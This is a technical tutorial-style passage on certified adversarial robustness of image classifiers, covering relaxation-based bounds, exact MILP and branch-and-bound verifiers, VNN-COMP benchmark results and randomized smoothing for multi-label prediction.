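For the network trained on adversarial examples, LP-ALL lowers the upper bound on robust error from 71.3% to 61.6%. The exact solver proves that this error is at most 34.4%, so at least 27 percentage points of the remaining gap come from the relaxation rather than from a weak attack. The fast bounds are therefore loose mainly because they treat neurons separately, and solving the same relaxation more accurately cannot remove that source of looseness.

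Another experiment compared certified radii with the sizes of the perturbations that PGD found. On MNIST, for normally and adversarially trained networks, the PGD perturbations were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radii, even with LP-ALL. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. This experiment is weaker evidence because it used only ten images per dataset and PGD gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

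Optimised slopes do not overcome the barrier. Xu and colleagues sometimes get tighter bounds than a linear program, but only when that program uses fixed hidden-layer bounds from a faster method. LP-ALL already uses the tightest hidden-layer bounds that the triangle relaxation allows.

### Getting past the barrier

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each ReLU separately, as a function of its incoming value alone. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) explains that separate relaxations lose the correlations between neurons in the same layer. Multi-neuron methods restore some of these correlations by adding joint constraints on small groups of neurons.

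Tang, Zheng and Liu, in *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification*, describe how a tool called PRIMA derives such constraints. Applied to the pair $y_1$ and $y_2$, the procedure works as follows:

1. Bound the incoming values jointly. Here $z_1 = p + q$ and $z_2 = p - q$ satisfy $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$, which is a diamond. Separate bounds give only a square that extends from −2 to 2 on both axes.
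2. Split the diamond into four pieces by the signs of $z_1$ and $z_2$. Within each piece, both ReLUs are exactly linear.
3. Add the outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ as extra dimensions and take the convex hull of the four pieces, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all.

The hull satisfies $y_1 + y_2 \le 2$, the true maximum. The two triangles alone allow a larger sum, because at $z_1 = z_2 = 1$ each output can reach 1.5.

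The number of groups limits the method. A layer of 1,000 unstable neurons has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and computing exact convex hulls takes a lot of computation. An earlier tool, kPoly, computed exact hulls but divided each layer into sets of at most five neurons and formed groups of up to three within each set. PRIMA approximates the hulls in polynomial time, so it can use larger sets and many more groups.

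Many groups are redundant. Tang and colleagues give an example with three neurons in which the constraints for two of the pairs imply those for the third. Their tool FaGMR estimates the volume of each group's hull before computing the hull itself, and skips groups with large volumes because those groups probably constrain little. It took 11.2% less time than PRIMA on average and verified at least as many problems. It verified 46.7% more problems than α,β-CROWN, a tool that combines linear bounds with case splitting. These are the developers' own measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and such comparisons can depend heavily on settings and time limits.

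*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a relaxation that gets past the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time. The triangle bounds a neuron's output using only the weighted sum $z$, whereas the new relaxation uses each of the values that enter the sum. For $y_1$, it replaces the upper line $\tfrac12(p+q)+1$ with two constraints, $y_1 \le 1 + p$ and $y_1 \le 1 + q$. For $y_2$, the constraints are $y_2 \le 1 + p$ and $y_2 \le 1 - q$. Adding $y_1 \le 1 + q$ and $y_2 \le 1 - q$ again gives $y_1 + y_2 \le 2$. In the paper's experiments, a fast algorithm based on this relaxation verified more inputs than the best possible method limited by the barrier.

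All labels in a multi-label classifier can share constraints on hidden neurons, just as they can share hidden bounds. Each label still needs its own linear program, so 80 labels require 80 programs per radius. It makes sense to run the faster batch first and use the stronger relaxation only for the labels it leaves undecided.

### Training a network for these bounds

Certified training makes the bounds part of the training loss. For a threshold readout, take the signs $s_i$ from the true labels and let $\underline{m}_i$ be the lower bound on the signed margin of label $i$ within the training radius. A natural loss is

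$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log\!\big(1 + e^{-\underline{m}_i}\big).$$

This is the usual cross-entropy loss for multi-label classifiers, with each margin replaced by its proved worst case. Lowering it makes the predictions more accurate and easier to certify.

Results by Salman and colleagues show how much training on a bound can change a network. At a limit of 0.1, Wong and Kolter's method proved a robust error of at most 18.3% for the network trained on the method's own bound, compared with at most 71.3% for a network of the same size trained on adversarial examples. Error on clean images was slightly higher after certified training, at 4.1% compared with 3.3%. At a training limit of 0.3, the clean error rose to 39.2%, which makes the certificates much less useful.

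Training with interval bounds has worked very well, even though they are the loosest of all. Salman and colleagues cite Gowal and colleagues, who trained with intervals and, after careful tuning, achieved the best verified accuracy of the time. Intervals are loose on ordinary networks, but training with them can change the weights so that the bounds become fairly tight. Intervals also take little compute, which makes it easier to train larger networks for longer.

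Another plausible reason is that some tighter bounds are harder to optimise. CROWN's adaptive slope jumps from 0 to 1 when $u$ passes $|l|$. For a neuron with $l = -1$, raising $u$ from 0.99 to 1.01 drops the lower line's minimum from 0 to −1, while the interval lower bound stays at 0. With CROWN, a tiny change in the weights can therefore cause a large change in the loss, which makes gradient steps unreliable.

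The experiments in this section all use classifiers with one correct class per image, so they don't show how well certified training works with 80 labels. The extra computation is small, but label imbalance may be a problem. For a photograph with three true labels, 77 of the 80 terms in the loss fall when the network lowers its scores. Training could therefore produce a network that predicts almost no labels, which would show up as low certified recall.

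## Deciding each label exactly

Fast bounds often leave a label undecided, meaning that the bound on its margin is negative but no attack has found a perturbation that changes the label. A complete verifier can settle such cases because it uses the two exact pieces of each ReLU instead of a relaxation. This takes longer because the search may have to consider both states of every unstable neuron, as Roth notes.

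### One binary variable for each unstable neuron

A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron with incoming value $z$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the encoding adds a variable $\theta$ that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, along with four constraints:

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le u\,\theta, \qquad a \le z - l\,(1-\theta), \qquad \theta \in \{0, 1\}.$$

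If $\theta = 1$, the last constraint becomes $a \le z$, which together with $a \ge z$ gives $a = z$. If $\theta = 0$, the third constraint becomes $a \le 0$, so $a = 0$, and the second then requires $z \le 0$. The solutions are therefore exactly the points on the ReLU's graph. A stable neuron needs no binary variable because its output is linear. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* encoded ReLU networks this way.

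If $\theta$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the four constraints allow exactly the triangle from the linear program in the previous section. A MILP solver starts from this relaxation and then fixes the binary variables one at a time, so tight bounds $l$ and $u$ save a lot of computation. For a neuron with $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, the relaxation allows an output of up to 1.5 when $z = 1$, although the true output is 1. With looser bounds of −3 and 9, it allows up to 3 for the same input.

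### The query for one label

Under the threshold readout, the solver checks label $i$ by minimising the signed margin $m_i$ over all permitted perturbations, subject to the constraints above for every unstable neuron. A positive minimum certifies the label. If the minimum is negative, the solution includes a perturbation that changes the label.

For label A in the three-label network, only unit 2 is unstable at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.5, so the program has one binary variable. The lowest possible score is −0.118, at the point $(0.882, 0)$, so A can fail. At a radius of 1.4, the lowest score is 0.020, which certifies A.

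The same constraints can give the true distance directly, if the solver minimises the size of the perturbation instead of the margin:

$$r_i^*(x) = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_i(\delta) \le 0.$$

Not every solver accepts the quadratic constraint that an $\ell_2$ limit adds, and most verifiers target the $\ell_\infty$ norm, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025). An $\ell_\infty$ verifier can still certify an $\ell_2$ ball by proving the property for the box around it, but its counterexamples may lie outside the ball. For instance, label B cannot change within the ball of radius 0.2. The box around that ball contains the point $(1.8, 1.2)$, where B's score is 0.1, but that point is at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.283 from the center.

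### Membership in the top k

Under the threshold readout, a label's status depends on one margin. Under the top-$k$ readout, a predicted label drops out only if at least $k$ other labels reach its score under the same perturbation. The query must therefore also search over which labels do this. One way to write it adds a binary variable $q_j$ for every other label $j$:

$$f_j \ge f_i - M_j\,(1 - q_j), \qquad \sum_{j \ne i} q_j \ge k, \qquad q_j \in \{0,1\}.$$

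Here $M_j$ is an upper bound on $f_i - f_j$. The constraint requires label $j$ to score at least as high as label $i$ when $q_j = 1$, and it always holds when $q_j = 0$. If no permitted perturbation satisfies all the constraints, label $i$ stays in the top $k$. For a label outside the set, the query reverses the inequality and requires at least $L - k$ of the other labels to score no higher than that label.

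Verifiers usually read queries in a standard format, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe as a list of alternatives, each made up of conditions that must hold together. A counterexample is an input that satisfies at least one alternative. For a threshold readout with 80 labels, the claim that the whole set stays unchanged needs 80 alternatives with one inequality each. Unless the query uses extra binary variables, the claim that a given label stays in the top $k = 3$ of 80 needs 79,079 alternatives with three inequalities each, one alternative for each group of three labels that could push it out.

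Checking whether the whole top-3 set stays the same is simpler, because it requires only the 231 separate score differences. Finding out which labels stay when the set can change requires the harder query.

In the three-label network with $k = 2$, A can overtake C at distance 1.0, and B can overtake C at distance 1.237. C stays in the top 2 until both overtake it at once, which first happens at distance exactly 1.25, at the point $(1.25, 2)$, where all three scores equal 2.25. The pairwise distances alone prove that C stays in the top 2 up to 1.237, since at most one other label can overtake it within that distance. They can't prove it between 1.237 and 1.25, because they don't show whether a single perturbation lets both A and B overtake C. The perturbation that lets B catch up at 1.237 leaves A behind C.

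### The three labels by activation pattern

Two hidden units give four activation patterns. Within each pattern the scores are affine, so the nearest failure is the closest point in a polyhedron. The table gives that point and its distance from the input $(2, 1)$ under the threshold readout.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | (1, 0), 1.414 | (1.9, 1.2), 0.224 | None |
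| On | Off | (1, 0), 1.414 | None | None |
| Off | On | (0, 1), 2.000 | (0, 1), 2.000 | None |
| Off | Off | (0, 0), 2.236 | None | None |
| True distance | | 1.414 | 0.224 | No limit |

The smallest distance in each column is the label's true distance to failure. A's nearest failing point, $(1, 0)$, appears twice because it lies on the face between two regions. The classifier stops predicting A there, and it starts predicting B just beyond $(1.9, 1.2)$. C has no failing point.

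These are the radii that linear bounds with optimised slopes had already certified.

### Branch and bound

Listing every pattern is feasible for two units but not for hundreds. Branch and bound avoids most of the list by ruling out many patterns at once. To decide whether a label can change within a given radius, it works as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the label's margin over the whole neighbourhood, for example with linear bounds. A positive bound proves that the label is robust.
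2. Otherwise, run the network on a promising point, such as the one that minimises the bound. If the label changes there, that point is a counterexample and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and split the problem into two branches. One adds the condition $z \ge 0$ and sets $a = z$, and the other adds $z \le 0$ and sets $a = 0$.
4. Repeat these steps on each branch until every branch has a positive bound or one yields a counterexample.

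A branch with no unstable neurons left is a convex problem that a solver can solve exactly. With $n$ unstable neurons, the search therefore ends after at most $2^n$ final branches.

For A at a radius of 1.5, the second step decides the label without a split. CROWN's linear bound is lowest at about $(0.94, -0.06)$, where the network gives A a score of −0.06.

A proof usually takes more steps. The small network from Singh and colleagues has inputs $p$ and $q$ between −1 and 1, and units $y_1 = \max(0, p+q)$ and $y_2 = \max(0, p-q)$. Suppose a label has the score $2.5 - y_1 - y_2$ and a threshold of 0. Linear bounds only show that $y_1 + y_2$ is at most 3, so the lower bound on the score is −0.5 and the label is undecided.

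The proof starts by splitting on the first unit. If that unit is off, the sum is $y_2$, which is at most 2, so the score is at least 0.5 and this branch is finished. If it is on, the bound on the sum is still 3, so this branch needs a second split. The sum is $2p$ with both units on and $p + q$ with only the first on, and both are at most 2. The label is therefore robust, and the proof checks three final branches instead of all four patterns. In a large network, closing a branch near the top of the tree can rule out billions of patterns.

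### Using the split in the bound

A verifier must use the condition that defines a branch when computing that branch's bound, or the split may not improve the bound. At a radius of 4, $x_1$ ranges from −2 to 6, and label C's score is $x_1 + 1$ in the branch with unit 1 on. If the verifier ignores the condition $x_1 \ge 0$, its lower bound is −1, the same as before the split.

The usual remedy is to subtract a multiple of the incoming value. In a branch where $z \ge 0$,

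$$m_i(\delta) \;\ge\; m_i(\delta) - \beta z \qquad \text{for any } \beta \ge 0,$$

so a lower bound on the right-hand side is also a lower bound on the margin. For C, the right-hand side is $x_1 + 1 - \beta x_1$. With $\beta = 1$ it equals 1 everywhere, which proves the branch. In the other branch the unit is off and C's score is 1, so the proof is complete. The verifier can choose $\beta$ by gradient steps, in the same way that it chooses the slopes of the lower lines.

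The tool α,β-CROWN is named after these two sets of variables, the slopes α and the multipliers β. As Kaulen and colleagues describe it, the tool computes the bounds on a graphics processor and splits neurons where the bounds fail. It also adds cutting planes, constraints that every true network behaviour satisfies but the relaxation may violate. In the small network, $y_1 + y_2 \le 2$ is an example. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the problem and tight values of $l$ and $u$ to a MILP solver.

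A recent addition, *Clip-and-Verify*, uses the linear constraints from the search to cut away parts of a branch that cannot contain a counterexample, which also tightens the bounds on hidden neurons. The paper reports that this more than halved both the number of subproblems and the running time on one set of control problems.

Other tools search differently. NeuralSAT uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from programs that solve logical formulas. After ruling out a branch, it records a combination of on and off neuron states that made the branch impossible, so it can skip later branches containing the same combination. PyRAT splits input ranges in small networks and neurons in larger ReLU networks.

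The choice of neuron to split also affects the size of the tree. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, describes one early method that computes quick bounds for each possible split and chooses the split with the tightest bounds. Another, VeriNet, estimates how strongly each neuron influences the bounds on the output.

### Sorting all the labels of one image

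A general-purpose verifier can check a multi-label classifier one label at a time, but it doesn't exploit relations between the labels. Mour and Drachsler-Cohen (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-label Neural Network Classifiers*, present MuLLoC, a dedicated verifier that takes a multi-label image classifier and a neighbourhood of inputs and determines which labels can change within that neighbourhood. MuLLoC is sound and complete, and they describe it as the first deterministic verifier to do this.

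They identify the main obstacle as a factor in the complexity that is exponential in the number of labels times the number of predicted labels. With 20 labels and three predicted, that product is 60. MuLLoC therefore tries fast queries first, which they call optimistic, and leaves the full problem for the labels that remain:

1. It samples inputs from the neighbourhood and runs the network on them. A sample on which a label changes proves that the label is not robust.
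2. It analyses relations between pairs of labels, using numerical optimisation and MILP. A pairwise proof can be valuable because it rules out many combinations at once. In a top-3 readout, for example, a label must stay if at most two others can ever overtake it.
3. It decides every remaining label with an exact mixed-integer encoding designed for multi-label classifiers.

Mour and Drachsler-Cohen tested MuLLoC on convolutional networks for three multi-label image datasets. MuLLoC took 23.22 minutes on average to classify all the labels as robust or not. The fast queries settled 96.84% of the labels, and the exact encoding handled the rest. These may still account for much of the running time, since an exact query can take far longer than a fast one.

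At this speed, exact answers for a whole label set are practical for a selection of important images. Testing 1,000 images one after another would take about 16 days. The high share of labels settled early is encouraging for larger label sets, but it probably depends on the radius. Most labels are easy to prove robust at a very small radius and easy to change at a very large one. Labels are difficult when their true distance is close to the radius tested.

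### Verifying several inputs together

A verifier can also share work between inputs. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen built BaVerLy, a sound and complete verifier that takes a set of inputs and a radius and decides for each input whether its prediction can change within that radius. It verifies small groups of inputs, or mini-batches, together.

Joining the neighbourhoods at the input does not work well, because even similar images are too far apart. The closest pair of MNIST test images has an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.33, while robustness tests typically use much smaller radii. A region that covers both images also contains many inputs in neither neighbourhood, and some of these may change the prediction.

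BaVerLy instead analyses each neighbourhood separately up to an intermediate layer and joins them there, since images of the same class tend to become more alike in deeper layers. It still has to group the images carefully. Suppose a neuron's incoming value lies between 1 and 2 for one image and between 1.5 and 3 for another. The joint range is 1 to 3, so the neuron is still stable. If the second range were −2 to −1, the joint range would be −2 to 2. The neuron would then be unstable, although it was stable for each image alone, and the number of possible patterns would double.

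BaVerLy avoids this by grouping inputs with similar activation patterns, and then encodes the rest of the network as a MILP. If the proof succeeds, every input in the group is robust. If it fails, the solver identifies one input that may not be robust. BaVerLy analyses that input separately and continues with the others, reusing results from the failed attempt. It also learns during the run which group sizes save the most time.

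On fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, BaVerLy was 2.3 times faster on average than verifying the inputs one by one, cutting the average total time from 13 hours to 5. In the best case it was 4.1 times faster, taking 6 hours instead of 24. Learning the group size contributed a factor of 2.5, so the method might save nothing with poorly chosen groups.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen used networks that predict one class, and they grouped only inputs of the same class together. A threshold readout would allow more flexible grouping, because inputs grouped for a query about one label need to agree only on that label. For example, one proof could show that "giraffe" stays absent for photographs of a beach and a kitchen, if the network processes them similarly enough. Such grouping would suit label sets in which most labels are absent from most images, but it remains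 untested.

### Network sizes within reach

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, gives the broadest comparison of current tools. In 2025, seven tools completed the evaluation on 16 regular and nine additional benchmarks. A tool earned ten points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. Kaulen and colleagues rank α,β-CROWN first with a score of 1,566.9, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. The next competition is scheduled for July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*), and its results may change this ranking.

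The table shows how many queries α,β-CROWN decided on a selection of the 2025 benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 131 | 19 | 150 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 and 1.1 million | 22 | 131 | 180 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 200 |
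| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 200 |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 200 |

Katz and colleagues studied the collision-avoidance networks in 2017. Some of the original queries took days or never finished, but three tools have now decided all 186 with a time limit of under two minutes each.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its queries are to decide. α,β-CROWN decided every query on VGG16 but only 63% of those on transformers about 2,000 times smaller, which contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Some of the VGG16 queries also let only one pixel change, which can leave most neurons stable, so the result does not imply that the tool could certify the same network when every pixel may vary.

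The number of unstable neurons matters more. The ReluSplitter benchmark includes both original networks and versions rewritten to have more unstable neurons while computing the same function. It contains 220 queries on networks of at most 625,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN decided 78% of the queries, PyRAT 35% and nnenum only 11%, although nnenum was one of the three tools that decided every collision-avoidance query.

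The tool's success rate on residual networks would be higher if the benchmark included all images, because its designers removed those that plain CROWN could already verify. However, they also used CROWN's bounds to train the CIFAR-100 networks, which makes these networks easier to verify than ordinarily trained ones of the same size.

These benchmarks test single-winner classifiers, but their queries are similar in size to those for a label set. A CIFAR-100 query combines 99 score differences to check whether any other class can win, while a whole-set query for 80 thresholds combines 80 margins. Finding out which labels are robust takes longer because the verifier cannot stop at the first failure. If each label gets the CIFAR-100 benchmark's limit of 100 seconds, 80 labels could take up to 2.2 hours per image.

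The queries in a benchmark based on the object detector YOLO are closer to multi-label claims. A query counts as proved if, under every allowed perturbation, at least one predicted box still identifies the same object, even if the box differs between perturbations. This is similar to guaranteeing that at least one label from a list remains. α,β-CROWN proved 61 of the 72 queries.

Competition results also depend on tuning, since developers can adapt their tools to the benchmarks. König instead ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 images per network. The study took about one year of graphics-processor time and 16 years of ordinary processor time. The main comparison used an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.012. On the ReLU networks without pooling layers, the three tools that use graphics processors gave these results:

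| Data | Queries | Decided by at least one tool | Decided by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,500 | 2,308 | 948 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

The tools complement one another, so a label that one verifier leaves undecided may be worth trying with another. The answers also differed by dataset. On MNIST, 2,180 of the decided queries were proofs of robustness. On CIFAR-10, 2,262 were refutations and only 102 were proofs, so complete verification there mostly showed that the networks were not robust at that radius.

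### When a complete verifier is wrong

Besides rounding, programming errors can make a sound and complete verifier give wrong answers. SoundnessBench, a VNN-COMP benchmark, tests for this with 50 queries that each have a hidden counterexample, so any reported proof is false. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 but reported proofs for 12 of the other queries, and CORA reported 18 proofs. The team behind α,β-CROWN designed the benchmark, which could have given its own tool an advantage, but the false proofs are still errors.

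Rounding also caused a dispute over counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once requiring an exact violation and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth.

The choice between exact scoring and scoring with a tolerance mattered most for the tool NNV on the CIFAR-100 benchmark. Under exact scoring, NNV came first with 190 claimed proofs out of 200 queries. α,β-CROWN had reported counterexamples for 29 of the same queries, so at least 19 of NNV's claims conflicted with a reported counterexample. With the tolerance, the judges counted 19 of the claims as wrong, and NNV's score fell to zero. NNV also includes a method that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees, so users need to know which method produced a result.

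A claimed proof is harder to check than a counterexample, because it may depend on thousands of branches. Researchers have begun building verifiers that record proofs a separate program can check, and Kaulen and colleagues name this as a long-term requirement for the competition.

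## Certifying large networks with random noise

The verifiers described so far analyze a network's weights, so they become slow, loose or both on large networks. Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network, so the network can have any size and any kind of layer. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, treats the network's predictions on them as votes, and computes a certified radius from the vote shares. The certificate applies to the classifier that the votes define, not to the network itself, and it holds only with a chosen confidence.

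### A radius from vote shares

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the result on which most later work builds. They start from any base classifier $f$ that picks one class, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry of the input. The smoothed classifier $g$ predicts the class that $f$ is most likely to pick under this noise. Suppose $f$ picks class A with probability at least $\underline{p_A}$ and every other class with probability at most $\overline{p_B}$. Then $g$ predicts A for every perturbation of $\ell_2$ size below

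$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_B})\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the radius is $0.25 \times (0.842 + 1.282) = 0.531$. The formula contains no weights, layers or activation patterns.

The proof is easiest to follow for a yes-or-no question. Suppose the base classifier $f$ answers yes on a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$. If an attacker moves the input to $x + \delta$, the noisy copies also shift by $\delta$. We know only $p$ about $f$, so we have to find the classifier with the same $p$ at $x$ whose share of yes answers falls the most after the shift.

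That classifier gives its yes answers where the shifted cloud is thinnest compared with the original one. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst set of yes answers is therefore a half-space, everything behind a plane perpendicular to $\delta$. This is an application of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests. Under the worst classifier, the share of yes answers at $x + \delta$ is

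$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $p = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the share is still at least 0.595 after a perturbation of size 0.3, and the certified radius is 0.421.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. For any perturbation larger than $R$, there is a base classifier that has the same probabilities at $x$ but whose smoothed version changes its prediction. If the base classifier is linear, the radius equals the true distance to its decision plane. A real network can be more robust than the worst classifier with the same probabilities, so the certificate may understate its robustness.

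They applied the method to full-resolution ImageNet with a ResNet-50, a standard image network. Lecuyer and colleagues had already used smoothing to train a certified ImageNet classifier, but with a looser guarantee. No other kind of certified defence had yet proved feasible at that scale. The last column of the table gives the noise level that worked best for each radius.

| $\ell_2$ radius | Correct without attack | Correct and certified | Best noise $\sigma$ |
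|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change ten pixels by 80 levels out of 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8. The noise is far larger, with an $\ell_2$ norm of about 194 for $\sigma = 0.5$ on a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph.

An $\ell_2$ radius of this size gives little protection in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. On the same photograph, a radius of 0.5 covers independent changes of up to 0.0013 per entry, about a third of one pixel level. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions that certify regions of other shapes, for example by using different amounts of noise in different directions.

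### The smoothed classifier and the base network

A smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and guarantees nothing about the base network's prediction. *Position* (2025) describes the first step of the method as recasting the model as a smoothed classifier, which is then certified. The base network and the smoothed classifier can disagree even on a clean photograph. Suppose the base network finds a dog in the original image but in only 30% of the noisy copies. The smoothed classifier takes the majority vote and predicts no dog, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ it keeps that prediction up to a radius of 0.262.

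Anyone who wants the guarantee must therefore deploy the smoothed classifier, which takes many forward passes per prediction. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction with 100 noisy copies of the image. Their procedure abstained when no class led clearly enough, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can also try to make the procedure abstain. A perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, and the procedure will then often abstain. The certificate guarantees that the ideal smoothed classifier's prediction will not change, but not that a finite sample will be enough to determine that prediction.

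### Confidence and the number of samples

Nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a deep network, so the certificate must use estimates. Cohen and colleagues first run the network on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class. They then draw 100,000 fresh copies and count how often the network predicts that class. Reusing the first batch would inflate the estimate for a class that led by luck.

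The Clopper-Pearson method turns the count into a lower bound on the true probability. If the class appears $m$ times in $n$ copies, the bound is the probability at which a count of $m$ or more would occur with chance $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the bound has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true probability, so the resulting radius is valid with 99.9% confidence. This confidence applies to each input separately, so 500 test images could produce up to 0.5 invalid certificates on average.

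The sample size limits the radius even when every copy gets the same vote. In that case the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so no radius can exceed

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n}).$$

For $\alpha = 0.001$, certifying a radius of $2\sigma$ takes at least about 300 copies, $3\sigma$ takes 5,100 and $4\sigma$ takes 218,000. With 100,000 copies, certification took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, using a single graphics card from 2018.

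### A separate vote for each label

The simplest extension to multi-label classifiers holds a yes-or-no vote on every label. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) notes in passing that a classifier with several outputs can count as several independent classifiers with one output each. For a threshold readout with $c$ labels, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the base network on a small batch of noisy copies and guess for each label whether it is present in the majority of them.
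2. Run the network on $n$ fresh copies and count how often each label appears.
3. For each label guessed present, compute a lower bound $\underline{p_i}$ on its probability. For each label guessed absent, compute an upper bound $\overline{p_i}$. Allow an error probability of $\alpha/c$ for each label.
4. Certify presence up to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_i})$ if the lower bound exceeds one half, or absence up to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1 - \overline{p_i})$ if the upper bound is below one half. Otherwise, abstain on that label.

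*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a generic version of this yes-or-no test, with the same kind of abstention. Each forward pass returns all the labels, so voting on 80 labels takes no more passes than voting on one.

Dividing $\alpha$ by the number of labels is the Bonferroni correction. It keeps the chance of any invalid bound for the image below $\alpha$, even though the counts all come from the same noisy copies and are not independent. The correction costs surprisingly little. Take 1,000 samples, 20 labels, $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. Each label gets an error probability of 0.00005, so a label that appears in all 1,000 copies has a lower bound of

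$$0.00005^{1/1000} = 0.9901,$$

and its radius is $0.5 \times 2.33 = 1.17$. No separate per-label radius can be larger with these settings. The cap would be 1.23 for a single label and 1.14 for 80. Raising the number of samples to 100,000 lifts the cap for 20 labels to 1.86.

The three-label network shows the effect of this cap. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the nearest face of its activation region is four standard deviations from the input $(2, 1)$, so nearly all noisy copies fall inside the region, where the network is affine. The network omits label B for about 81.4% of the copies and predicts A and C for practically all of them. If the counts match these shares, the radii are as follows.

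| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distance for the base network | 1.414 | 0.224 | No limit |
| Smoothing, 1,000 copies | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Smoothing, 100,000 copies | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.94 |

With exact probabilities, B's radius would be 0.224, because smoothing is exact for affine classifiers. The certified radius is slightly smaller because the probabilities are estimated. The radii for A and C both stop at the cap, although C can never change. On a network this small, linear bounds are better in every respect, and smoothing is worth using only when the network is too large for them.

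Like other label-by-label methods, separate votes also can't prove that one of two labels always remains when either could be lost alone.

### Certificates for one label in the top k

A top-$k$ readout needs a different argument, because a label can stay in the output with far fewer than half the votes. In *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) keep a base classifier that picks one class per noisy copy, but let the smoothed classifier return the $k$ classes with the most votes. They compute a radius within which a given label $l$ stays among these $k$ classes.

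For $l$ to drop out of the top $k$, $k$ rivals must all reach its vote share, so the proof bounds the vote share of the weakest of the $k$ strongest rivals. One upper bound uses that rival's votes alone, and the other uses the total votes of several rivals, since the weakest of them has at most the average. The radius comes from the smaller of the two bounds.

Jia, Cao and colleagues proved that their radius, like the single-label one, is the largest that can be certified from the vote probabilities. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a radius of 0.5, they certified that the true class stayed first on 46.6% of test images, in the top three on 57.8% and in the top five on 62.8%.

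For an image with several true labels, one can compute this radius for each label and count those whose radius exceeds the chosen limit. However, the method pools only the rival labels. It handles the true labels one at a time, so it does not account for cases where one true label gains the votes that another loses.

### MultiGuard's two sets of labels

MultiGuard, the smoothed multi-label classifier from Jia and colleagues, treats the true labels jointly. Its base network returns the $k'$ highest-scoring labels for each noisy copy. The label probability $p_i$ is the probability that label $i$ is among them:

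$$p_i = \Pr\big(i \in f_{k'}(x + \varepsilon)\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The smoothed classifier then returns the $k$ labels with the highest probabilities. $k'$ and $k$ can differ. For example, if $k' = 1$ and $k = 3$, each noisy copy contributes one label and the final output has three. Because every copy contributes exactly $k'$ labels, the label probabilities add up to $k'$.

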